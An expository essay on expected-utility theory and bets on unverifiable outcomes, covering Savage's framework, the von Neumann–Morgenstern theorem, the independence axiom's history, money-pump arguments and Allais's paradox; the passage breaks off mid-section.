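# Expected Utility and Bets on Outcomes That Cannot Be Verified

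## Bets, probabilities and three kinds of unverifiable outcome

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how an agent, meaning any person or organisation that can deliberate and act, should rationally choose without knowing what each option will bring. The agent should give every possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. For each option, the agent should multiply each outcome's utility by the probability that the option leads to that outcome and add up the products, then choose the option with the highest total. Most of the justification for the theory comes from two theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one in the 1940s for gambles with known probabilities, and Leonard Savage proved the other in 1954 for agents who must supply the probabilities themselves.

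In most textbook gambles, the coin lands or the horse wins, and the bookmaker pays. Many real choices are never settled this way, and it is not obvious how much of expected utility theory still applies when nobody can check the probability or when nobody ever learns the outcome.

### A ticket on Mars

Suppose someone offers to sell a ticket for $25 that pays $100 if microbial life ever existed on Mars. Most of the vocabulary for describing this offer comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), the revised edition of Savage's 1954 book. A *state* is one way the world might be, complete in every respect that matters to the choice, and exactly one state is the true one. An *event* is a set of states. "Mars once had life" is an event that includes states in which life died out early, lasted, or existed in only one crater. A buyer who cares only about the money can ignore these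 distinctions and work with two states, life and no life. How much detail to include is a matter of judgment, and Savage admitted that he could not formulate rules for it.

An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with. Savage's word is "consequence", and he meant it widely, to include health, the approval of friends or the will of God as well as money. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. The offer comes down to two acts:

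| Act | Mars once had life | Mars never had life |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket for $25 | gain $75 | lose $25 |
| Decline | no change | no change |

Declining is a *constant act*, which gives the same outcome in every state. A *lottery*, unlike an act, is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as a 30 per cent chance of gaining $75 and a 70 per cent chance of losing $25. The Mars ticket becomes a lottery only when somebody assigns those probabilities.

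On Savage's rough definition of *preference*, an agent prefers one act to another if it would choose that act when offered only those two. His rough test for indifference was whether adding a tiny bonus to either act would make the agent choose that act. An agent who would buy the ticket at a cent less than $25 and refuse it at a cent more is indifferent between buying and not buying at $25. Many economists think preferences are just such dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice.

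### Expected money and expected utility

If the agent gives life on Mars a probability of 0.3, the ticket's expected payout is 0.3 × $100, or $30, which is $5 more than the price. An agent who maximised expected money would buy the ticket.

Now suppose that the agent has $100 in the world. Buying means a 0.3 chance of ending with $175 and a 0.7 chance of ending with $75. The expected sum is $105, against $100 for declining, and yet a cautious person might well decline, because the $25 would hurt more than its share of the $75 would please. To capture this, let utility be the logarithm of total wealth, so that each further dollar counts for less than the one before:

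buy: 0.3 × ln 175 + 0.7 × ln 75 ≈ 4.572

decline: ln 100 ≈ 4.605

Declining has the higher expected utility, because the gamble is worth the same to this agent as having about $96.70 for certain. If the agent had $10,000, buying would have the higher expected utility under the same formula. The choice switches at a wealth of about $181. It depends on wealth because wealth changes how much the money is worth to the agent, while the facts about Mars and the ticket stay the same.

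The idea goes back to a Latin memoir that Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738, later translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The expected payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that the poor man would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. So he proposed averaging the utilities of the gains, where earlier mathematicians had averaged the gains themselves. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. On this assumption, a fair bet lowers the player's expected utility. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on an even chance holds a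 position worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats. Bernoulli had set out to explain why no sensible person would pay much to play a coin game with an infinite expected payout. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar solution ten years earlier.

The logarithm is Bernoulli's hypothesis about people and money, and the modern theory does not depend on it. Contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, whether selfish or not. This measure has to capture how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The best outcome is staying dry without an umbrella to carry, the second best is staying dry with one, and the worst is getting wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and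 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4. Any account of utility therefore has to explain what determines the sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

### What a representation theorem proves

The Mars ticket pays either $100 or nothing, never the average of $30, so we need a reason to care about the average. One traditional reason is that someone who takes the same gamble many times independently will almost certainly average something close to its expected value in the long run. That is a decent reason for a casino, but it does little to justify using the average for a bet on Mars, which has only one history. The encyclopedia makes the same objection about choosing a career or a spouse.

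Representation theorems take another route, starting from the agent's preferences and imposing axioms on them. Transitivity, for example, requires that an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are utilities for which the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The agent therefore chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility. Savage's version derives the probabilities from the preferences too.

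The "as if" matters because the proof says nothing about how the agent thinks. A shopkeeper who has never heard of probability can satisfy the axioms by habit, temperament or luck. The same preferences also fit more than one description. An agent whose bets fit a probability of 0.3 for life on Mars could also be described as having a confidence of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and as subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 before weighing the options. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but only the first contains a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg have all objected that an agent who can be represented by probabilities and utilities need not *have* them.

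A defender can reply that having a degree of belief simply consists in having the matching preferences, which closes the gap by definition. But if the agent's 0.3 is just its willingness to bet, then the number depends on there being a bet that the agent can take seriously, and it is doubtful that there is one for Mars. A defender can instead say that facts about belief hold independently of preference and determine which description is right, but then has to say what those facts are.

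The proof also doesn't justify the axioms. It only derives numbers from them, so someone who thinks it sensible to violate an axiom can accept every step of the mathematics and still reject the advice.

The theory can be read *normatively*, as an account of how agents ought to choose, or *descriptively*, as an account of how they do choose. By 1990, experiments had found violations of most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These findings count heavily against the descriptive reading, but they do not settle the normative one, just as common mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. Savage compared his axioms to logic, which describes human thinking only crudely but is a much better standard of consistency. He used them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". When he caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he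 felt the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He conceded that he had no real answer for a person who felt no such discomfort. What follows concerns the normative reading, except where the evidence is about how people or machines actually behave.

### Three senses of "unverifiable"

People call the outcome of a bet unverifiable for at least three reasons, and each creates a different problem for expected utility theory.

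Expected utility theory is designed for choices whose outcomes the agent cannot know *at the moment of choice*, so this mildest complaint poses no difficulty for it. Savage's own example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The outcome of each act depends on the state of the egg, and the theory uses states, acts and probabilities to handle this kind of choice. If the cook knew the true state, she would only have to pick the act with the best outcome, as Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) point out for the general case in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*.

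A more serious complaint is that nobody supplies the *probability* and nobody can check it. A gambler who trusts a roulette wheel can take the probability of each number as given, at 1/37. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics for the region but must still judge whether they apply to this mountain today. Since Frank Knight's work of 1921, economists have called the gambler's situation *risk* and the mountaineer's *uncertainty*. The Mars ticket is much closer to uncertainty. On the views that Savage called objectivistic, probability belongs only to repeatable processes such as coin tosses, and "the probability that Mars once had life" is either meaningless or equal to 1 or 0. On the personalistic view that he defended, the 0.3 measures one person's confidence, and another reasonable person with the same evidence may say 0.6.

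Finding out the truth does not end that disagreement. If a rover found an undisputed fossil tomorrow, both agents would know that Mars once had life, but neither would have learned what the probability had been the day before. The difficult questions are therefore where the probability comes from, what makes one probability better than another, and whether a rational agent needs a single probability at all.

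The remaining complaint is about *settlement*, when somebody declares the bet won or lost and pays. If microbes lived on Mars but left no detectable trace, the ticket wins by its own wording, but no one will ever pay. Savage's formalism leaves this problem out. Events in his scheme are timeless, and they obtain or fail to obtain whether or not anyone finds out. One of his examples is the noon temperature on the site of Chicago for every day since the year 1. But an outcome is something that happens to the agent, and a payment that depends on an unknowable fact never happens. A real issuer pays on evidence, so the state "Mars once had life" has to be split into one state in which somebody establishes that it did and one in which nobody does. The ticket brings in $100 only in the first. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that anyone would ever find traces of that life, the probability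 of payment falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the expected payout from $30 to $15. At $25 the ticket is now a bad buy even for someone who cares only about expected money, though the agent's opinion about Mars has not changed.

It also matters who can establish the fact. The ticket holder, who stands to gain, might be a geologist with convincing evidence in a rock, while the issuer, who would have to pay, cannot test the rock and has good reason to doubt her. The price of the ticket then depends on trust, and on what the issuer would accept as proof, at least as much as on the probability that ancient microbes existed.

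The problems with probability and with settlement can occur separately. If someone tosses a fair coin over the side of a ship at night, the chance of heads is known to be one half, but nobody will ever find out how it landed. Schmeidler and Wakker describe the reverse situation, in which a market vendor must decide whether to order 50 portions of ice cream for the next day, when he would make $50 in good weather and lose $50 in bad. He has to estimate the probability of good weather himself, but he will know the outcome by the next evening. The Mars ticket may have both problems, so an agent's refusal to pay $25 for it is hard to interpret. The agent might think life is unlikely, be reluctant to name any probability, or suspect that the issuer will never pay.

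## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for known probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered only lotteries, in which the probability of each outcome is part of the offer, so they could set aside the question of where probabilities come from. They set out to show that utility can be measured numerically, which many economists doubted. The ordinalists accepted that a person prefers $1,000 to $400 and $400 to nothing, but denied that utility had any size beyond this order. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, explains that this threatened the whole idea of maximising expected utility, because calculating an expected utility requires numerical utilities to average.

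In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that we can also ask people about gambles. Suppose someone would rather have $400 than an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. We could not have inferred that from how they rank the three sums. They compared utility to heat, whose theory began with the sensation that one body feels warmer than another, before anyone could say by how much. Bernoulli had derived the value of a gamble from how much people want its outcomes. As the History of Economic Thought Website points out, von Neumann and Morgenstern instead started with preferences between gambles and deduced the utilities of the outcomes.

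### The four axioms

The notation pA + (1 − p)B means the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may be outcomes or further lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome with probability 1. The usual modern form of the theorem has four assumptions about an agent's preferences between lotteries.

*Completeness* requires that, for any lotteries A and B, the agent likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A. If both are true, the agent is indifferent between them. A woman with job offers in Oslo and Lisbon may find them equally good, but then an extra $100 from the Oslo employer should make her prefer Oslo. If she is just as torn after the raise, she neither prefers one job nor is indifferent between them, and completeness rules that out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked readers to accept the picture of a person with such "all-embracing"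 preferences only "for the moment".

*Transitivity* is the same condition as in the previous section, applied to lotteries. A commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, should like the train at least as much as driving.

*Continuity* requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C. For example, a stranded traveller has a guaranteed seat home tomorrow morning. He can give it up and go on standby for a flight tonight, but if he fails to get on, he is stuck until next week. He will take the risk if his chance on standby is close to 1 and refuse if it is close to 0. Continuity requires that he be indifferent at some chance in between. An agent that would accept no risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B violates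 the axiom. Instead of indifference, Schmeidler and Wakker require that some mixture of A and C be better than B and some other mixture be worse. Given the remaining axioms, the two versions are equivalent.

*Independence* requires that, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above 0, the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes pA + (1 − p)C at least as much as pB + (1 − p)C. Suppose one raffle offers a one-in-ten chance of a weekend in Rome, another offers the same chance of a bicycle, and the losers in both get an umbrella. Someone who prefers the weekend to the bicycle must prefer a ticket for the Rome raffle, and must still prefer it if the losers in both raffles get chocolates instead.

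### From preferences to numbers

Suppose a buyer faces lotteries over $1,000, $400 and nothing. We assign $1,000 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. We then ask her what chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as $400 for sure. If she answers 0.6, the utility of $400 is 0.6.

That one answer determines how she must rank every lottery over the three prizes. For example, she might have to choose between a 0.9 chance of $400 and a 0.5 chance of $1,000. Since $400 is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of $1,000, a 0.9 chance of $400 is as good as a 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 chance of $1,000. That is better than a 0.5 chance of $1,000, so she should take the gamble on $400, although its expected payout is $140 lower.

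| Lottery | Expected money | Equally good chance of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 chance of $400 | $360 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 chance of $1,000 | $500 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 chance of $1,000 and 0.5 chance of $400 | $400 | 0.50 |

She must also be indifferent between the bottom two rows. If she strictly prefers one, either her answer of 0.6 was wrong or she has violated an axiom.

The general proof uses the same method. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity imply that at least one is best and at least one is worst. If the agent is indifferent between best and worst, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and every outcome can have the same utility. Otherwise, let L(p) be the lottery that gives a best outcome with probability p and a worst outcome with probability 1 − p.

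A higher chance of the best outcome makes L(p) better. For example, L(0.7) and L(0.4) both contain a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 0.3, where L(0.7) gives the best outcome and L(0.4) gives the worst. The agent prefers best to worst, so by independence it prefers L(0.7) to L(0.4). The same argument works for any other pair of chances.

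It follows that each outcome x is as good as exactly one of these lotteries. A best outcome is as good as L(1), and a worst outcome is as good as L(0). Any outcome in between is, by continuity, as good as L(p) for some chance p, and there is only one such p because a lottery with a higher chance would be better. The chance p for which x is as good as L(p) is called the utility of x, written u(x).

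Now take any lottery P that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace x₁ with L(u(x₁)). The agent finds the two equally good and the rest of P is the same, so by independence it is indifferent to the exchange. Replace the other outcomes in the same way, one at a time. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between P and the final result, in which every branch ends in the best outcome or the worst. The total chance of the best outcome is now

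p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the expected utility of P. Any other lottery Q is likewise as good as an L whose chance of the best outcome equals Q's expected utility. Since the agent prefers the L with the higher chance, it prefers P to Q exactly when P has the higher expected utility.

The proof therefore derives the average without appealing to the long run, and it applies even to a gamble that the agent will take only once. Schmeidler and Wakker note that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient. An agent that maximises expected utility will satisfy all four, so nobody can keep the theory while rejecting one of them.

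### The axiom that the book left implicit

Independence justifies every exchange in the proof, but von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it explicitly, either in the second edition of 1947 or in the third of 1953. They had promised to publish their proof in a periodical, but instead added it as an appendix to the second edition. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, describe the confusion that followed the omission of independence and explain where the axiom was implicit.

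In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a "utility" can be read as a class of lotteries that the agent finds equally good, which is assigned a number only later. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that one can mix two such classes with given probabilities, just as one can mix two lotteries. But mixing "everything as good as A" with "everything as good as C" has a definite result only if it makes no difference which member of each class is used. This condition is the form of independence used for the exchanges in the proof.

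Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared replacing a lottery with an equally good one to replacing an object on a scale with another of equal mass, which leaves the total mass unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker reply that measurement has established this beyond dispute for masses, whereas research on choice has amply shown that people do not always treat equally good lotteries as interchangeable. So even as a rule for rational agents, the axiom needs an argument other than the analogy with mass.

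Norman Dalkey explained the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the condition in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, neither claiming to have invented it. In 1952 Edmond Malinvaud was the first to show in print how the book had assumed it. Several later writers wrongly credited Paul Samuelson. In 1950 he had convinced Savage that expected utility needs the condition at full strength, and Savage had convinced him that it was a reasonable demand on a rational agent.

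Samuelson's favourite argument for the independence axiom was that the prizes in a lottery are "mutually exclusive", a phrase von Neumann and Morgenstern had also used. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, so nobody can value a collection of shoes by valuing each shoe separately. But a lottery gives the agent only one of its prizes. If the prizes are a weekend in Rome and an umbrella, the agent never gets both, so the umbrella cannot make the weekend any better or worse.

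This argument is good against one kind of interaction between prizes, but it may not rule out every kind. An agent that receives only one prize may still care whether that prize was certain, or what it would have won had the draw gone differently. Maurice Allais presented famous counterexamples based on such concerns in 1952.

### The zero and the unit

We could have chosen values other than 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 20 and getting $1,000 has a utility of 70. The buyer's $400 must then have a utility of 50, which is 0.6 of the way from 20 to 70. The 0.9 chance of $400 has an expected utility of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47, and the 0.5 chance of $1,000 has 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45, so the buyer still prefers the 0.9 chance of $400.

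No other freedom remains. Suppose that v is another scale whose expected values match the agent's preferences. Since x is as good as L(u(x)), v must give the two the same value:

v(x) = v(worst) + u(x) × [v(best) − v(worst)].

Once we choose the values of v for the worst and best outcomes, every other value follows. Temperature works the same way, and Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in where they put zero and in the size of a degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such scales with Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, where a higher number means only that one mineral can scratch another, so any change that preserves the order is harmless. With utilities, such a change can alter which gamble ranks higher. Squaring the buyer's utilities keeps $1,000 at 1 and nothing at 0 but lowers $400 from 0.6 to 0.36. The 0.9 chance of $400 then has an expected utility of only 0.324, which is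 less than the 0.5 for the 0.5 chance of $1,000 and contradicts her preferences.

So it means nothing to call one outcome twice as good as another on this scale, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Ratios of utility gaps are meaningful because they are the same on every permitted scale. For example, the gap between nothing and $400 is always one and a half times the gap between $400 and $1,000. Since each person's scale has its own zero and unit, the theorem gives no way to tell whether Alice's 10 is more than Bob's 10.

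### Does it measure strength of desire?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern said they had "practically defined" numerical utility as whatever makes it legitimate to take expected values. On that definition, the buyer's 0.6 summarises how she would choose between lotteries and may be no guide to how strongly she wants the money. But they also wrote that if a person prefers the middle of three outcomes to an even chance of the other two, there is a "plausible base" for estimating that the step from worst to middle counts for more than the step from middle to best. That encourages something like the conclusion that the buyer wants the first $400 one and a half times as strongly as the next $600. Economists have argued over whether utility in this sense is the measure of strength of preference they had long sought or something new, and Fishburn and Wakker decline to take a side.

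Suppose Anna and Ben both report that going from $0 to $400 would matter as much to them as going from $400 to $1,000. To give up $400 for a chance of $1,000, Anna would need at least a 0.5 chance of winning. Ben would need at least 0.6, because he dislikes leaving things to luck. If we set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $1,000 at 1, the utility of $400 is 0.5 for Anna and 0.6 for Ben. If their reports are accurate, Ben's utility in the theorem reflects both how strongly he wants the money and how he feels about risk.

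A defender of the stronger reading can say that Ben's dislike must be of something, such as the worry before the draw or the regret after losing, and that the description of the outcome should include it. "Nothing, after a lost gamble" is then worse than plain "nothing", and Ben's utilities may agree with his reports. But the outcomes now depend on the gambles that lead to them, while the proof requires that the same outcome can be moved freely from one lottery to another. The defender could also doubt that Anna's and Ben's reports measure anything precise.

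The theorem holds whether or not utilities measure how strong desires are. Utilities that match preferences between lotteries are enough for choosing between lotteries. Using them to show that one desire is stronger than another requires a further argument.

### What the theorem assumes about probability

The proof takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as long-run frequencies. They noted that many people regard probability as a subjective estimate, but said that this view "would not serve our purpose", which was to construct a numerical utility for an individual. When someone turns down a gamble, she may care little for the prize or think it unlikely, and the refusal alone does not show which. If the probabilities are fixed in advance, only the utilities are left to find. In a footnote, they added that a reader who objects to frequencies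 could axiomatise probability and preference together. They left the details for another occasion, and Savage later worked out such a system.

*Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective* (Hu, 2009) makes the frequency interpretation exact. It starts from preferences between infinite sequences of outcomes, in which each outcome has a limiting relative frequency, and uses three axioms that translate those of von Neumann and Morgenstern one for one. But a buyer usually faces one draw, and to apply a frequency to it, she has to treat the frequency as a guide to that particular case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected-utility theory works equally well with objective chances, with an agent's own degrees of belief, or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

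The agent must also accept the stated probability. Suppose a seller announces a 0.6 chance of $1,000 and the buyer, who doesn't trust him, treats it as 0.5. If she finds the gamble exactly as good as $400, an observer who believes the announcement will set her utility for $400 at 0.6. Her actual utility is 0.5, and the difference comes from her distrust of the seller.

Another assumption, the *reduction of compound lotteries*, is that a 0.9 chance of a 0.6 chance of a prize is the same as a 0.54 chance of the prize. The modern version of the theorem needs no separate axiom for this, because it defines a lottery as a list of outcomes with their total probabilities, and both descriptions produce the same list. The multiplication is correct only if 0.6 is the chance of winning the second draw *given* that the agent has won the first. An agent may still not regard the two arrangements as equivalent,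 because two draws provide two rounds of suspense, which some people enjoy and others hate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their system excluded such a "specific utility of gambling", and thought that it "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level".

Finally, the agent must have preferences over all possible lotteries over the outcomes, including many nobody will ever offer. Schmeidler and Wakker say this assumption is sometimes "heroic". In the games that von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind, a player can create a lottery over her own strategies by tossing a coin, but she cannot do the same with the outcomes. Nobody can sell a patient a 0.6 chance of perfect health and a 0.4 chance of death, so a utility for her present condition would have to be based on her answer to a hypothetical question.

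### What this means for the Mars ticket

We can apply the theorem to lotteries over the Mars ticket's three outcomes: a gain of $75, a loss of $25 and no change. For the cautious agent with $100 and logarithmic utility, if we give the gain a utility of 1 and the loss a utility of 0, no change has a utility of (ln 100 − ln 75) ÷ (ln 175 − ln 75), or about 0.34. That agent should accept any lottery between the gain and the loss if the chance of winning is above 0.34, and refuse it if the chance is lower.

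But the ticket is not yet one of these lotteries, because it comes with no probability of payment. Fishburn observes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory does not address subjective probability, although Savage's proof uses the theory. If two agents have the same utilities, but one puts the chance of payment at 0.2 and declines the ticket while the other puts it at 0.6 and buys, both satisfy all four axioms. An agent that will not name a probability and cannot decide whether to buy also violates no axiom, because completeness applies only to lotteries.

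## Why obey the axioms, and why some refuse

Savage had no real answer for someone who has circular preferences and isn't bothered by them. Other decision theorists have tried to supply one with *money pumps*, sequences of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of the method. It presents pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to a pump for continuity.

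### Transitivity and the dean's three contracts

Gustafsson begins with an academic in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate, because the title is worth more to her than $500, and she prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

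| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, $5,000 | Assistant, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant, $6,000 | Associate, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate, $5,500 | Full, $5,000 | $60 |

She is back where she started, $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

This works only if her preferences stay the same throughout, each is worth $20 to her, and she takes every offer without thinking about the next one. If she knew all three offers in advance, she would see that she was going to accept the third, so trading assistant for associate would lead her back to the full professorship, $60 poorer. She would rather stay an assistant professor and be only $20 poorer, so she would stop after one trade, with a contract she prefers to her original one.

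A cleverer dean can exploit her foresight. He announces three offers in advance and says he will stop once she accepts one. He will first offer to let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer a free swap to associate, and if she refuses that, a free swap to assistant. She reasons backwards. She would accept the assistant post at the end, so when he offers the associate post, she will be choosing between associate and assistant, and she will take associate. Her choice now is therefore between associate and full less $20. If $20 is small enough, she prefers full less $20 and pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

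In this version of the money pump, each move that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading. According to *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, this matters because older pumps worked only if the agent still trusted itself to act rationally later, even after it had acted irrationally.

The professor's best reply is that she can decide at the outset to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects that when the dean finally offers the assistant post, she prefers it to what she has, so if she refuses it, she acts against her own preference. If adopting the plan has changed her preference, she has escaped by giving up her circular preferences, which is what she should do according to the argument. If she refuses because she hates being pumped, she is letting an opportunity she has already lost influence her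 choice, even though refusing can't recover it.

These objections assume that only what is still ahead should matter to a choice. People who keep resolutions often disagree, and the trades themselves don't show that they are wrong. Arguments against violating completeness and independence depend on the same premise.

Another reply is that some preferences only seem circular. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home makes him a coward only when the alternative is mountaineering. If he cares about that, "home" names two different outcomes and his preferences are not circular. Gustafsson allows us to separate outcomes in this way only when it is rational to care about the difference. Without such a limit, we could explain away any circular preferences, but the limit makes the argument depend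 on a view about what people may reasonably care about.

The dean's scheme also leaves part of the axiom undefended. As Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out, the classic pump covers only circles of strict preference. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. She cares only about taste, so she is indifferent in the first two comparisons. Her preferences are not transitive, but she would not pay to move between cups that taste the same. Gustafsson therefore turns to gambles, here on the roll of a die:

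| Gamble | Roll 1 or 2 | Roll 3 or 4 | Roll 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| H | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| K | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

She is indifferent between what G and H give her on a roll of 1 to 4, and prefers what G gives her on a 5 or 6. If she follows the rule that a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better is always preferable, she must prefer G to H. The same reasoning makes her prefer H to K and K to G, so her strict preferences form a circle. But with a fair die, all three gambles offer the same chances of the same cups, and she may sensibly refuse to pay to swap one for another. With a loaded die the chances are no longer the same, but the fair die has already given her a reason to doubt the rule.

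### Completeness and the job in Lisbon

The woman with job offers in Oslo and Lisbon prefers the Oslo job with an extra $100 (A+) to the Oslo job without it (A). But she cannot rank either against the Lisbon job (B).

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent who has to choose something might choose arbitrarily, and that an arbitrary choice is evidence of neither preference nor indifference. This is a reply to the view that whatever she chooses shows what she prefers.

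Completeness requires only that a person be disposed to rank any two options when she compares them. Gustafsson likens her to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without having every sum stored. This makes it seem less absurd to require a preference between every possible pair of options, but it does not show what is wrong with comparing the jobs carefully and still finding no ranking.

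A money pump might show this. Suppose she starts with A+. Someone offers her B in exchange, and she accepts because she does not think B is worse. The same person then offers her A for B, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has the Oslo job without the $100, which she could have kept by not trading.

However, her preferences did not require her to accept either trade. Thornley proposes a policy for such agents: never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up A+, she may keep B but may not take A. Keeping B doesn't go against any preference, because she does not prefer A to B.

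Thornley argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose the policy did force it to. The agent would have turned down X and then faced a choice between Y and Z. The policy would rule out Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Since Y and Z are both worse than X, an agent that planned ahead would never have turned X down.

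Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump is weak, because the exploiter might only end up swapping one job for the other. He builds another pump meant to compel. Suppose the woman has the plain Oslo job, and a trickster announces four offers. Accepting any of them ends the game.

1. Pay $100 and keep Oslo.
2. Pay $200 and keep Oslo.
3. Swap Oslo for Lisbon.
4. Swap Oslo for Lisbon and pay $100.

If she reaches the last offer, she might choose either Oslo or Lisbon less $100, because she cannot rank them. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with Lisbon less $100 and cannot get her anything she prefers to Lisbon. If she is cautious, she accepts the third offer and takes Lisbon. The second offer is then a choice between Oslo less $200 and Lisbon, which she also cannot rank. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with Oslo less $200 and cannot get her anything she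 prefers to Oslo less $100, so she accepts it and pays the $100.

The argument depends on her being cautious, but she doesn't seem to need to be. She can refuse every offer and keep Oslo without ever choosing an option she thinks worse than the alternative. Thornley's policy allows this, and it protects her if she refuses the first offer. She will not pay $200 after refusing to pay $100, or take Lisbon less $100 after refusing Lisbon. The policy lets her take Lisbon at the third offer, but that costs her nothing and she does not think Lisbon worse than Oslo.

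Gustafsson objects that the plain Lisbon job is no longer available by the last offer, so she has no reason to care that she once turned it down. But she only needs some way to choose between options she cannot rank, and consulting her past choices is as good a way as any. Resolute choice is easier to defend here than it was for the professor, who needed a reason strong enough to refuse a post she preferred.

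### Independence and Allais's gambles

In the modern version of Allais's example, which Gustafsson uses, a person chooses between gambles 1 and 2 and, separately, between gambles 3 and 4.

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose 1 over 2 because they do not want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose 4 over 3 because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in 4 is much larger.

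No utilities fit both choices. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 2, then

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

If gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than gamble 3, then

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other, however the person feels about money.

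Savage made the popular choices himself when he first saw the problem, with prizes half as large. He then imagined the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

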